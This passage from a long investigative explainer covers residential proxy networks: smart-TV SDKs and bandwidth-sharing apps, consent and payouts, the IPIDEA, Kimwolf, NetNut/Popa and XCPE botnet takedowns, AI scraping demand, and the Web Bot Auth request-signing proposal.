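In June, Spur had published a Samsung Pac-Man screen that offered viewers a choice between adverts and Bright Data. If the screen came from the same game, Play.Works had turned off the SDK by the time mnemonic looked. The press was covering television proxies heavily in those weeks, but mnemonic had no older records to check whether Play.Works had reacted to the coverage.

mnemonic also warned that a change on the server could activate more than 400 million proxy nodes, the number of homes that Play.Works says it reaches. This overstates the risk in one respect. When the switch was on, the game showed a consent screen before it relayed anything, so the change would produce 400 million requests for consent at most. The stronger point concerns app stores. The Pac-Man app that Samsung reviewed consists of about 20 lines of code that load the real game from the publisher's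 server, and the publisher can alter the game whenever it likes. The settings for the football game gave the location of its consent screen in the same way, so a reviewer who approves the wording today can't be sure what viewers will read next month.

Bright Data's public settings also list its partners. Include Security identified several, including Play.Works and the company behind the messaging app Viber. It points out that a name on the list shows only that an integration may have existed at some time, and that establishing more would require inspecting each current app. mnemonic did that for Play.Works.

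Corrons and Rubín note that both television makers have since acted against such apps. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Bright Data had already dropped Google's, Amazon's and Roku's platforms.

### Who presses "accept"

Bright Data denies that it enrols people quietly. It told Techopedia that every user starts opted out and sees a dedicated screen, separate from installation, that names Bright Data and has two clearly labelled buttons. People who decline can keep using the app, and those who accept can leave later in two steps. The company told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that a second audit by the accounting firm PwC has since covered its practices.

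The evidence from televisions supports part of Bright Data's account. Spur and mnemonic photographed the screens, and mnemonic found nothing hidden the way malware is. Hola, the free VPN from which Bright Data grew, is harder to reconcile with that account. Silent Push's *How Peer2Profit and Astroproxy Turn Your Bandwidth Into Someone Else's Product* reports that Hola's licence agreement lets the company enrol free users in Bright Data's network, and that they can opt out only by moving to a paid plan. Taking part is therefore a condition of using Hola for free, though other apps may have different rules.

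An audit can confirm that the consent screen appears and that a button works, but it would take a different kind of test to find out whether the person holding the remote understood the screen or was the right person to ask. The football game that activated the SDK in mnemonic's test was rated G, for general audiences, and the researchers thought a child might well accept just to reach the next screen. Bright Data says it never shows the consent screen where parental controls are on, which protects children only in homes where an adult has set those controls.

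Publishers have a financial incentive to get users to agree. Roettgers, in *Your smart TV may be scraping the web for AI*, says Bright Data pitches its service to streaming companies as a way to earn money without adverts or high fees, provided they can persuade viewers to opt in. Bright Data pays developers a monthly fee for each user who does, according to Coppock (2026) in *The Hidden Risks of Bandwidth Sharing*. A publisher paid this way earns only advertising revenue, if any, from a viewer who reads the opt-in screen carefully and declines.

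All three prompts that Sutter examined also included a clause allowing the proxy to keep running after the user closes the app. Colin could finish his puzzle and go to bed while his television went on fetching pages. By the following year he might not remember having agreed, and the television would do little to remind him. Massive, another vendor, conceded to Spur that an owner has no practical way to verify what passes through the device, and said this was partly deliberate. It had once offered sliders for how much bandwidth to share, but people turned them up until their own connections slowed and then blamed the product, so it now offers only on and off.

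That is a reasonable answer about sliders, but it doesn't explain why an owner couldn't have a monthly total, or a list of the websites that strangers visited through their connection. The software needs each website's name to connect to it, so it could record the names without decrypting traffic.

### What people think they are sharing

The security company Gen surveyed American consumers about residential proxies in 2026. Corrons and Rubín report that 8.8% correctly identified how the proxies work, while 17.2% said they currently used an app that rewards them for sharing unused bandwidth. After Gen explained the arrangement, 76.5% said it would concern them if outsiders used their home connection this way.

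The first two figures imply that at least 8.4% of respondents, or 49% of users, were using such an app without knowing how residential proxies work. This minimum assumes that everyone who answered correctly was a user, so the true share is higher if any non-user answered correctly.

Coppock also reports, apparently from the same survey, that 29% had installed a bandwidth-sharing app at some point. Only 33% of all respondents thought that an app which "shares your unused bandwidth" could create privacy or security risks, and 32% said they wouldn't know what the phrase meant.

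Gen's list of key findings gives percentages but not the number of respondents or the questions. The number matters less, because even a random sample of 500 people would put the margin of error on the 8.8% at about 2.5 percentage points. The wording of the questions could matter a great deal. If a question had four answers to choose from, people who guessed would be right a quarter of the time, so a score of 8.8% would mean that many chose "don't know" or that one of the wrong answers was attractive. People can also misunderstand the term "residential proxy" and still grasp that an app lets strangers use their internet connection. The 32% who didn't understand "share your unused bandwidth" is more relevant for judging consent screens, because apps use that phrase.

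The 17.2% also looks too high. It would mean roughly 45 million American adults, more than double the Digital Citizens Alliance's estimate of 20 million affected connections, which includes hijacked ones. Gen itself found proxy software on only about 56,000 of the American Windows computers it protects. Some respondents were probably thinking of other apps that pay rewards, such as shopping or survey apps. If so, the minimum of 49% is unreliable too, since it would include people who have never shared a connection. But people like Colin, who agreed to share his connection in return for fewer adverts in a game, might have answered no.

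The 76.5% figure doesn't show that three quarters of people would refuse. Saying you are concerned takes no effort, and describing "third parties routing traffic" through your home makes that answer more likely. A better test would show some people the screen from a real app and others a version that states the amount of data, the kinds of customer and that relaying continues after the app closes. If acceptance were much lower in the second group, the original screen left out something people cared about.

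Evidence from actual installations is consistent with the survey. Van Rijswijk-Deij learned from educational institutions that some users had never knowingly installed the exit software on their devices, and concludes that this casts doubt on providers' claims of ethical sourcing. The study examined software that people supposedly install themselves, which should be the easiest kind to inform them about.

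### What a gigabyte sells for and what the household gets

The page description for Bright Data's *Residential Proxies Pricing* advertises prices from $5.88 per gigabyte. In August 2026, list prices on the page itself ranged from $8 per gigabyte without a commitment to $5 on a $1,999-a-month plan, and a coupon halved them for three months. The table below shows what different amounts of relayed data would sell for at the lowest discounted price, the advertised price and the highest list price. The last column uses the average rate that Khan and colleagues earned from seven other companies' apps.

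| Data relayed in a month | At $2.50 per GB | At $5.88 per GB | At $8 per GB | Owner's payment at $0.30 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MB, the default in the country table | $1.25 | $2.94 | $4.00 | $0.15 |
| 1.5 GB, Bright Data's stated average | $3.75 | $8.82 | $12.00 | $0.45 |
| 200 GB, the Wi-Fi limit | $500 | $1,176 | $1,600 | $60 |

According to Bright Data, almost no devices match the bottom row, and the middle row is closer to an ordinary device. At the advertised price, a household that relays the average amount generates about $9 of sales a month. With a television game, the household gets fewer adverts in return, which may be a decent deal for someone who dislikes adverts and has unlimited data.

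Khan and colleagues recorded what each app paid them up to July 2024.

| App | Data relayed | Payment | Payment per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeygain | 48 GB | $20.55 | $0.43 |
| IPRoyal Pawns | 55 GB | $11.48 | $0.21 |
| Packetshare | 51 GB | $10.34 | $0.20 |
| Repocket | 10 GB | $7.20 | $0.72 |
| Proxyrack | 3 GB | $2.07 | $0.69 |
| earn.fm | 9 GB | $1.69 | $0.19 |
| PacketStream | 2 GB | $0.21 | $0.11 |
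| Bright Data's VPN | 190 GB | Free VPN | None |

The rates for the smallest amounts are rough because the study rounds the data to whole gigabytes. Seven paying apps earned $53.54 in total, with each running for three to eight months. The 190 GB that went through Bright Data's VPN would have sold for $1,117 at the 2026 advertised price. In exchange, the team got a little over four months of VPN use, worth perhaps $26 at the $6 a month that Huang and colleagues gave as the price of an ordinary VPN.

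In a few cases, what a company pays can be compared with what it or a partner charges for the same kind of connection. Honeygain is a subsidiary of Oxylabs, whose residential traffic starts at $4 per gigabyte, about nine times the rate Honeygain paid in the Dutch test. IPRoyal's 2022 price of $7 was about 33 times the roughly 21 cents it paid in 2024.

The cleanest test of the link between a recruiter and a seller comes from Silent Push, a security company. It ran the Peer2Profit app on a fresh home IP address, and about ten minutes later Astroproxy was offering that address for sale.

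| Type of connection | Peer2Profit pays | Astroproxy charges | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | $0.28 per GB | $7.60 per GB | 27 |
| Mobile | $0.35 per GB | $13.44 per GB | 38 |
| Data centre | $0.10 per GB | $3.95 per GB | 40 |

A high markup doesn't by itself prove that anyone was cheated. The sellers also pay for gateways, staff, sales and any customer screening, so Silent Push is wrong to call the difference profit. Unused bandwidth is worth nothing to a household with an unlimited plan, so by that reasoning any payment leaves the owner better off.

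But the table also shows that "bandwidth" is a poor name for the product. Astroproxy charges $3.65 more for a gigabyte from a home than for one from a data centre. The device's owner gets 18 cents of that premium, or about 5%. An app that asks you to share spare bandwidth describes the part of the deal that burdens you least, and leaves out that customers are paying extra to use your home connection's good reputation with websites.

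### What can happen to a willing owner

Data use is the easiest burden to document. Every page crosses the home connection twice, first from the website to the device and then from the device to the proxy company, so relaying 1 GB can use 2 GB of an allowance that counts both directions. This hardly matters at Bright Data's stated average, but use can be heavy on other networks. Khan and colleagues cite an American PacketStream node, from a study by Huang and colleagues, that generated 2.7 TB in six months, or about 450 GB a month. On a plan with a data cap, charges for that much data could easily exceed what the app pays.

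The owner may also be breaking a contract. Khan and colleagues write that most internet providers forbid customers to resell their connection, and that the apps don't warn users of this when they register. Providers may not always enforce the rule.

What other people do through an owner's connection is a more serious worry, and there is reasonable evidence about the traffic they send. Khan and colleagues looked for connections whose technical characteristics matched Evilginx, a program that sits between a victim and a real login page and steals the password. PacketStream produced 286,037 matches, but almost all were the app contacting its own company, which matched because both programs use the same programming language. On other networks, some matches led to login pages for PayPal, Outlook, Booking.com and other services, so phishing is a likely explanation. IPRoyal Pawns had 13,283 matches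 in total, Packetshare 12,050 and Honeygain 5,675. Bright Data's VPN carried more data than all the others together and had two matches.

That finding favours Bright Data and is consistent with its claim to vet customers. But the evidence comes from only one machine for each company, and the analysis would have missed a phisher who altered the program's characteristics.

The same machines mostly made very small contributions to scraping. On 16 May 2024, the Bright Data machine sent one request to a travel website. Within an hour, a technology company protecting the site blocked 9,099 requests with the same signature from 9,021 addresses. The owner of any one address had done almost nothing, like Colin on the night the Norwich shop's website stopped taking orders.

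There is less evidence on whether consenting owners then come under suspicion. QuoIntelligence's *Residential Proxies Hide Inside Everyday Apps. Users Carry the Risk* (2026) lists investigative scrutiny among the consequences, and the FBI (2026) warns that criminals use these networks to hide their identity and location. Khan and colleagues cite the 911 S5 network, where bomb threats were traced to the computers of uninvolved people, but those people were victims whose machines criminals had taken over. These sources establish that a willing owner could come under the same suspicion, but not how often this happens.

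Many sources say that proxy use damages an IP address's reputation, but the damage is poorly measured. IPinfo, which sells data about IP addresses, says that owners see more CAPTCHAs, are blocked by some websites and may have trouble delivering email. *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Digital Citizens Alliance examined addresses at seven proxy providers and found that databases had flagged 85% of those addresses as probably linked to fraud. In 2017, Mi and colleagues found only 2.2% of proxy addresses on blacklists.

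Abuse may have grown since then, but the two studies also counted different things. A blacklist records reported misconduct, while a fraud score can be high only because the address belongs to a known proxy network. If that happened here, the 85% partly measures how well the databases recognise proxies. Neither figure measures what the household experienced. Researchers could test that by running a bandwidth-sharing app in half of a group of similar homes and counting the puzzles and refusals in all of them.

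Proxy software can also give strangers access to the rest of the home network, a danger few owners would think of. A device that relays traffic sits on the same network as the router, the printer and any cameras, so the proxy company has to stop customers from reaching them. Sutter reports that Bright Data's television software contained a list of private addresses it refused to contact, but that Spur found no comparable list in its samples from Massive and Honeygain. Oxylabs replied that it blocks such access on its servers and in the SDK, and that updates take time to reach televisions. Massive said its controls were mainly on its servers, where an outsider can't inspect them.

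Silent Push tested Astroproxy's filter against such access on a device the researchers had enrolled themselves. They got past the filter and reached the settings page of a home router. They told Astroproxy before publishing, but it did not fix the fault. The test demonstrated a weakness on one network, on a device whose owner had installed the app openly and agreed to its terms.

Finally, the person who agrees to run exit software does not always own the connection that carries the traffic. van Rijswijk-Deij found signs of exit software at about 80% of the institutions connected to a large national research and education network. The traffic rose and fell with the working week and the academic term, which suggests that most of it came from personal devices on campus. A student may knowingly agree and receive the payment, but the IP address belongs to the university. If a customer of the proxy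 network attacks somebody through such a connection, Sundvall and Brunsdon write, the victim's investigators will correctly trace the attack to the organisation, which will then have to show that it was only a relay.

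## Devices whose owners did not agree: investigations and seizures

Suppose that another line in the Norwich shop's log leads to a flat in Cardiff, where Megan watches football on a cheap streaming box she bought online. The box was relaying strangers' traffic before she had finished setting it up. Unlike Colin, she had no button to press. No screen mentioned the relaying, and nobody pays her for it.

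Hijacking a device is a crime, and a court can seize the web domains used to control it. Police and technology companies can therefore do more about boxes like Megan's than researchers can about apps like Colin's. They announced at least five operations against proxy suppliers in 2026. The IRS's *Authorities dismantle global malicious proxy service that deployed malware* (2026) describes one against SocksEscort, which ran on infected home routers. Krebs on Security, a news site, reported another in March against four botnets. Google took part in the other three.

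| Network | When and by whom | Devices | What they took |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPIDEA | January, Google and partners | Millions | Domains |
| SocksEscort | March, US Justice Department and foreign partners | Thousands of routers | A few dozen domains |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf and two others | March, United States, Canada and Germany | More than 3 million | Online infrastructure |
| NetNut, also called Popa | July, FBI, IRS, Google and partners | At least 2 million | Hundreds of domains |
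| XCPE | October, Google and partners | More than 1.3 million | Control domains and servers |

The device counts are the investigators' own estimates. One box can belong to several of these networks, so adding the numbers up would count some homes more than once.

### How a device joins without its owner

The FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks*, a public notice from March 2026, lists several ways devices end up relaying traffic, including proxy SDKs, bandwidth-sharing apps and infected household gadgets. It adds that criminals may infect a gadget after sale, while the buyer downloads the apps it requires, and that pirated games and films can also carry the malware. Free VPNs enrol people through terms of service that hardly anyone reads.

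The FBI considers devices enrolled in a proxy network through a clause buried in a VPN's terms to be enrolled without consent. But proxy providers point to such terms when they call their proxies "ethically sourced", Maynard Koch of the Technical University of Dresden told iTnews (*AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*).

People who follow the usual advice to keep their software up to date can also install an exit node without knowing it. SmartTube is a free, open-source program for watching YouTube on a television. Someone compromised its code in 2025, and Qurium (2026), which hosts websites and investigates attacks on them, found proxy software in all versions from 28.56 to 30.51. The first of these came out in June, and users discovered the problem in November, when Android's built-in security flagged the app.

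Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that Videostrong, which makes Android TV boxes, developed the XCPE botnet's backdoor itself and sold criminals access to the infected boxes. Google tests Android devices for security, but Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that Videostrong's boxes loaded the malware only when the buyer first switched them on. Google says it has fixed that weakness, and it has cut ties with Videostrong. *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* (anoni.net community, 2026) notes that some of the models were certified, so Megan could have checked for Google's certification and still brought one home. Investigators also found the malware in karaoke machines, digital signs and telehealth devices.

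### IPIDEA and its many names

Until January 2026, the Chinese company IPIDEA ran what Google believed was one of the world's largest residential proxy networks. Many of its customers knew it by other brand names. Storyboard18 reports that Google linked it to at least 13 proxy brands, more than 600 Android apps and over 3,000 Windows files. TechRadar names ABC Proxy, PIA S5 Proxy and Tab Proxy among the brands, along with two VPNs, Galleon and Radish, and says they all shared the same backend.

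MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Disrupts Major Residential Proxy Network Linked to Global Cybercrime* reports Google's finding that many of the devices had joined without clear consent, through SDKs inside other apps or misleading bandwidth-sharing schemes. The arrangement was hard to notice because the VPNs did what their users wanted. Someone who installed one to watch foreign television could watch it, but their device also became an exit node.

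The software on an exit node finds the proxy company's servers by looking up a domain name. Google took legal action to seize the domains that controlled the devices, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). A device that can't find its server gets no jobs, but the proxy software stays installed until it is removed separately. Play Protect, Android's built-in security, now removes and blocks apps that contain IPIDEA's SDKs, according to Paganini's *Google targets IPIDEA in crackdown on global residential proxy networks* (2026). Google said the operation had cut the pool of devices by millions.

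Google justified the action partly by who was using the network. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that in one week of January, more than 550 hacking groups that Google tracks used addresses the company had identified as IPIDEA exit nodes. They included groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, and some were breaking into companies' systems or trying common passwords on many accounts. This is strong evidence that serious attackers relied on IPIDEA, but it doesn't show whether they accounted for most of the network's traffic or a tiny part of it.

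### From one infected box to the rest of the home

Aisuru became known as a botnet that knocked websites offline by flooding them with traffic. By October 2025 it had infected at least 700,000 routers, cameras and similar devices. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that its operators had rebuilt the malware so they could rent these devices to proxy companies, which draws less attention than a record-breaking attack and brings in money every month.

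Someone who controls infected devices can sell proxy access directly, or install a proxy company's SDK on the devices and collect the money meant for an app maker. The operators of Kimwolf, an Android version of Aisuru, did both, according to *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* by Synthient, a company that tracks proxy networks and sells the data. They offered unlimited traffic for $1,400 a month, which would buy 175 GB from Bright Data at its list price of $8 per gigabyte. In December 2025, Synthient observed Kimwolf installing a commercial SDK called Byteconnect. When Synthient connected to that SDK, it saw a surge of attempts to log in to email accounts and popular websites with stolen passwords.

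A consent screen doesn't protect owners here, because whoever controls the box can accept on their behalf. In the Dutch test of bandwidth-sharing apps, a single machine earned $20.55 from Honeygain over several months. At that rate, 100,000 hijacked boxes would earn about $2 million over the same period. Proxy companies may pay app makers on different terms, and might not have enough customers to keep that many boxes busy. Still, a criminal who controls many boxes could profit from payments that are too small to interest most households.

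Kimwolf's operators found most of their victims through other people's proxy networks, using the same kind of weakness that Silent Push demonstrated on Astroproxy's. They sent requests through IPIDEA's network that were addressed to the exit node itself or to other devices in the home, instead of to a website. Many cheap TV boxes accept maintenance commands without a password, as did 67% of the Android devices that Synthient examined in IPIDEA's pool. Kimwolf typically infected a vulnerable box within minutes of the box joining the pool. By the end of December 2025, Synthient estimated that Kimwolf had spread to more than 2 million devices, which appeared under about 12 million IP addresses a week.

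IPIDEA had not closed the security hole that Kimwolf's operators used, but Synthient says IPIDEA was not involved with them. On 17 December, Synthient warned 11 leading proxy providers, all of which were vulnerable to some degree. IPIDEA blocked access to home networks on 28 December. Brundage, Synthient's founder, said in July that resellers had been much slower to act than the bigger companies. By then, other botnets had copied the method.

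### NetNut and the Popa botnet

After Google's action against IPIDEA, many customers moved to NetNut, a proxy company owned by Alarum Technologies, an Israeli firm listed on Nasdaq. Some of the evidence about where NetNut got its addresses came from the website of Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, which was in the same position as the Norwich shop's. In May 2026, the site received page requests from about 1.35 million addresses in more than 7,300 networks. Qurium investigated whose addresses they were.

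The pattern of countries led Qurium to Popa, a proxy component that criminals had added to a botnet of Android TV boxes. A device with Popa looks up one of a few domains, which sends it to one of more than 300 servers for jobs. The domains followed a naming pattern, so Qurium used one known domain to find dozens more. It then searched a public malware database for programs that had contacted these domains and found nearly 5,000 files, many of them apps for watching pirated television. When Qurium ran the installer of MediaGet, a file-sharing program, on an isolated computer, the computer registered with a Popa server and began to receive proxy jobs.

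Qurium linked Popa to NetNut through older evidence. One of the earliest domains belonged to NinjaTech, a Latvian company registered in 2020 in the name of Moishi Kramer, who helped build NetNut and is now a senior executive there. RoboVPN, a VPN from an Alarum-owned business, contained a component that contacted Popa's servers. Qurium concedes that none of these links would be enough alone, and shared history doesn't show who was running the servers in 2026.

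Synthient had more direct evidence. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in June that Synthient had examined the traffic leaving Popa devices and recognised requests from NetNut's customers. This shows that NetNut was selling access to Popa devices, but not that it controlled them. NetNut could have bought the capacity from another company, and Synthient had also seen Popa devices carry traffic for IPIDEA.

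Kramer denied that he or NetNut operated Popa's infrastructure. He said that NinjaTech had sold the software about five years earlier, that it was designed to run only after an app had obtained consent, and that he couldn't control what later owners did with it. Qurium's analysis partly supports his claim about the design. The software contained consent components, but the apps never called them. Synthient examined more than 20 publishers of Popa apps and saw none ask for consent.

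Qurium also found that an early control domain held a list of 94 apps that were allowed to run the software. Whoever kept that list knew which apps carried it and could have refused those that didn't ask users for permission. This weakens the idea that suppliers of such software can't know where it ends up, though it doesn't establish who ran Popa in 2026.

Alarum called the researchers' conclusions inaccurate and rejected the word "botnet". It said its software shared bandwidth without compromising devices, and NetNut emphasised consent and checked its customers. Spur had reported ten days earlier that anyone could sign up with NetNut, pay and start routing traffic without verifying a company.

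On 2 July, the FBI and the IRS's criminal investigators seized hundreds of domains, and a seizure notice replaced NetNut's homepage. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) treats NetNut and Popa as one network of at least 2 million devices, and says NetNut built it by distributing SDKs for smart TVs, streaming boxes and other household devices. In one week of June, Google saw 316 separate clusters of hostile activity, from criminals and spies, come through suspected NetNut exit nodes. Like the IPIDEA figure, this counts attackers and not their share of the traffic. Some of the activity may also have come through another company's network, since an address in NetNut's pool could have been in another company's pool at the same moment.

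A lawyer for Alarum told Krebs on Security (2026) that the company would cooperate fully so that investigators could hold accountable those responsible for any misuse. That wording presents Alarum as a victim of its customers, but the seizure raised questions about the company's own conduct, and within days Alarum's website also carried an FBI notice. AIMultiple reports that Alarum temporarily paused traffic through the affected services while it investigated.

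### How a respectable brand comes to sell these addresses

Suppose the developer of Ruth's agent had no dealings with NetNut. The developer hired a well-known scraping vendor, which hired a proxy brand that promised its households had consented. The agent's request could still go out through Megan's box, because the brand may be reselling access to another provider's devices.

NetNut let other companies sell its network under their own names (white-labelling), and Google has high confidence that many popular proxy brands did this. Chris Formosa of Black Lotus Labs, the security arm of the internet carrier Lumen, said that Popa's addresses appeared in "tons of different services" because so many companies resold NetNut. Google has also found that when an operator loses devices, it buys capacity from competitors. A customer who checked a brand's sources before choosing it may therefore later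 have their traffic routed through different homes under the same contract.

IPinfo told iTnews that 46% of the residential proxy addresses it tracked appeared in more than one provider's pool at the same time, and that one appeared in 101 pools. Providers affiliated with IPIDEA shared between 74% and 88% of their addresses with at least 11 other services.

Proxy pools can overlap without resale. MediaGet contained SDKs from four proxy networks, including Bright Data and Popa, so one computer running it could appear in four pools even if the companies had never dealt with one another. Several homes can also share an IP address. But for a buyer who wants to know whether the device's owner agreed, overlap without resale is hardly better. Even if the owner accepted Bright Data's terms, that permission wouldn't cover what Popa does on the same machine.

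Synthient saw several larger providers add Kimwolf's devices to enlarge their own pools. The providers' customers could not tell which requests went through an infected box.

Even a company that recruits its own exit nodes can end up with infected ones. When Google took down XCPE, it named the proxy SDKs that the infected boxes routinely downloaded, including AppSalt, also known as Honeygain. AppSalt belongs to Oxylabs, which describes its pool as "consenting, informed users". Synthient found the same software on a popular box sold under the MECOOL brand. Oxylabs did not reply to Krebs on Security. Nothing published shows that Oxylabs knew about the boxes or how much of its pool they made up, and the criminals who installed the SDK had an incentive to pass as an ordinary app maker.

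In October 2025, Spur singled out Oxylabs and Bright Data as companies that hold video calls with customers and forbid resale. These checks are useful, but they apply to the people who buy traffic, so a company can know all its customers and still not know who plugged in its exit nodes.

### Whether AI companies are paying for hijacked boxes

Krebs has argued since October 2025 that demand for AI data is fuelling this trade. One of his sources, Spur co-founder Riley Kilmer, said AI had turned scraped data into a commodity and given a disreputable business "a veneer of legitimacy". In early 2026, Brundage told iTnews that AI "definitely seems to be driving demand" for residential proxies.

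Some evidence supports this beyond the motive that websites' barriers give scrapers. Proxy sellers court AI companies, and NetNut told marketers in early 2026 that "every AI company needs data". Brundage found a proxy seller advertising cheap traffic to scraping companies, and its addresses matched the Aisuru botnet one for one. That finding comes closest to connecting hijacked devices with commercial scraping, though the advertising doesn't show that any scraping company bought the traffic.

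Synthient's own *Who Are The Victims of Residential Proxies?*, published in June, complicates the claim. It analyses traffic leaving several SDKs, mainly Popa, and concludes that proxy companies overstate the role of AI to clean up their image. Most of that traffic supported abuse of banks, advertising networks and shops. Video streaming and other media made up 41% of Popa's targets, and advertising 9.3%. In an earlier sample from IPIDEA, advertising fraud, password attacks and attempts to break into home networks were much more common than anything else.

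Brundage's comment and his company's report can both be right, because AI could account for much of the recent growth and still be a minority of the traffic. Synthient accepts that AI brings in significant revenue. The traffic categories don't show what proportion comes from AI. The 41% could include both people breaking into streaming accounts to resell them and AI developers collecting video to train their models. Synthient attributes it to a mixture of scraping, password attacks and bots, with only moderate confidence. It adds that a single big customer can change what an SDK carries, so one month's sample may not resemble the next.

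None of these investigations has published customer records, such as an invoice, an account name or a job log, that connect a hijacked device to an AI developer. Qurium traced the flood of traffic at the journalists' website to a proxy network but not to the customer who ordered it. That customer might have been collecting training data, building a news database to sell, or trying to silence the reporters. Krebs's June article goes too far when it cites security experts as saying that an unofficial TV box is "almost certainly" helping to train AI models. Given Synthient's figures, Megan's box is at least as likely to be clicking on advertisements.

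NetNut's records might answer the question, at least where they list more than a reseller or a scraping vendor. Alarum has promised to cooperate with investigators, who could ask for the records. An AI company listed there could have been gathering training data or fetching pages for people like Ruth. The request times in the logs could help distinguish the two, because a page fetched for a user has to be requested within seconds of that user's question.

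### What happens to Megan

The owner of an infected box faces all the risks that a willing owner does, but doesn't get a free game in exchange. Google warns that internet providers may also block the household's own traffic. If the box joins a botnet such as Aisuru, it can also harm other customers of the same provider. Attacks from infected homes have sent out so much traffic that they slowed or interrupted those customers' service and, in some cases, damaged the provider's equipment.

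Megan's first difficulty is finding out whether one of her devices is in a proxy network. Synthient has a web page where visitors can check whether the company has seen their IP address in one. A positive result is useful only if the address is hers alone and hasn't changed recently, and it doesn't identify the device. Krebs, who has covered the subject for years, told a reader that spotting the device from network traffic is beyond the ability of most internet users and probably many security experts.

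After the NetNut operation, Google Play Protect warned users and disabled apps that contained NetNut's SDKs. But Play Protect only covers certified devices, and most boxes in the Popa botnet run unofficial versions of Android without it. The owners of these boxes are therefore the least likely to learn that their devices are infected.

A seizure also leaves the software on the device. In September, two months after the FBI took NetNut's domains, Gen still counted about 474,000 active Windows users with NetNut's software. A dormant exit node can become active again if its operators find another way to reach it. After Google and its partners disrupted a related botnet in June 2025, someone registered 32 new domains for Popa between the 5th and the 16th of that month, according to a count of Qurium's list.

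Even if Megan identifies the box, resetting it may not help. The FBI says that malware installed at the factory can survive a reset and that the owner may have to reinstall the operating system, which few people know how to do on a television box. Synthient advises wiping or destroying boxes infected with Kimwolf. As of 8 November, Google had published no steps for removing XCPE from boxes already sold, according to *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes*. Megan would probably throw the box away and buy another.

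Megan could report it to the FBI's online crime centre, which accepts complaints from suspected victims of proxy services. The FBI asks for the date, time and type of activity where possible, but Megan knows only that she owns a box. The proxy company holds the records of what the box did, and it identifies her only by an IP address.

Getting money back would be harder still. The online shop can blame the manufacturer, which may be in China. The proxy company can say that it paid an app maker who had promised to get consent, and the software's author can say, as Kramer did, that he sold it years ago. Alarum's investors have lost money over Popa, as its shares fell by about two thirds in the week after the seizure. Google's account of the operation lists disabled accounts, blocked apps and shared intelligence, but no payment to the people whose connections NetNut sold.

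## Can agents identify themselves in a way websites can check?

A developer or scraping vendor that is willing to identify itself could save investigators much of the work of tracing its requests by proving its identity with each one. A self-declared User-Agent can't prove identity. Lists of IP addresses are somewhat better, but cloud companies rent the same addresses to one customer after another.

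The leading proposal is Web Bot Auth, under which a fetcher adds a cryptographic signature to its requests. Cloudflare published the idea in May 2025, and *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, took up the draft on 1 September 2026, but it is not yet a standard.

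### How a fetcher signs a request

Suppose the scraping vendor in Ruth's case decides to sign its requests. It creates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed place on its own domain. Only someone with the private key can produce the vendor's signature, but anyone can check it with the public key.

When the vendor's fetcher asks the Norwich shop for the page about the pump, it adds three lines to the request.

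| Line | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The web address that leads to the vendor's public key |
| Signature-Input | A list of the signed parts, the times at which the signature was made and expires, and an identifier for the key |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The signature must cover the vendor's entry in the first line, the two times, and either the shop's domain name or the full address of the page. If anyone changes one of these parts in transit, the check fails.

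The shop's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles the shop's traffic, downloads the key from the address in the first line. It then uses the key to check that the signature matches the request, and checks that the expiry time hasn't passed. It can store the key for later requests, but it also has to record which address each key came from. Otherwise an impostor could sign with its own key, put the vendor's address in the first line, and have the request credited to the vendor.

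Meunier and Major distinguish three results. A request is verified if everything matches and invalid if something doesn't. It is unverified if the website can't obtain the key, which is not evidence of bad faith because the vendor's server may be down.

The expiry time matters because a signature can be copied. If the signature covers only the shop's domain name, anyone who copies it can request any page on the site in the vendor's name until it expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether a signature has been used before.

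Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, was also worried about copying, and told an IETF mailing list that the signing method might be too weak for this purpose. He and a colleague proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would not work on another connection. The September draft does not require this.

A stolen private key is a bigger problem, because the vendor cannot cancel it. The vendor can only remove the matching public key from its file and wait for websites to refresh their stored copies. In the draft's example, a website may keep a copy for a day.

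### What the shop learns from a valid signature

A valid signature proves that somebody with the vendor's private key signed those parts of the request, but the shop learns much less about everyone else on the request's path.

| Party in Ruth's case | What the vendor's signature shows |
|---|---|
| Scraping vendor | Its key signed the request |
| Developer of the agent | Nothing, unless the developer signs too |
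| Ruth | Nothing |
| Proxy company | Nothing |
| Colin | Nothing, including whether he agreed to relay the request |

Even the first row is weaker than it looks, because anyone can register a new domain, publish a key there and produce valid signatures. A "verified" signer may still be dishonest. Meunier and Major accept that a signer can abandon one address and set up another. They designed the system for operators that want websites to recognise them from one visit to the next.

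That would still help the shop's owner a lot. If the nine thousand requests had been signed, she could have sorted her log by signer and found a name to write to in a few minutes, without asking Colin's internet provider. To prove her case later, she would need to keep the signed lines, the public key and a note that the check succeeded, since the vendor may have replaced the key by then.

The signature doesn't depend on the IP address, so the request would pass the check whether it came from the vendor's data centre or from Colin's television. But if a request had a scraping vendor's signature and came from a Swansea internet provider, that would suggest the vendor had relayed it through a home. The shop still wouldn't know which proxy company had supplied the connection, and only that company's records could show how it had recruited Colin.

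### When another company makes the request

Whoever sends the request normally signs it, so the shop would see the vendor's name, not the developer's. The same applies to hosted browsers. Rijo reports that Amazon's service for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, signs its browser traffic with its own key. Amazon plans separate keys for its customers, but until then a website can tell that a request came from Amazon's service but not which customer ordered it.

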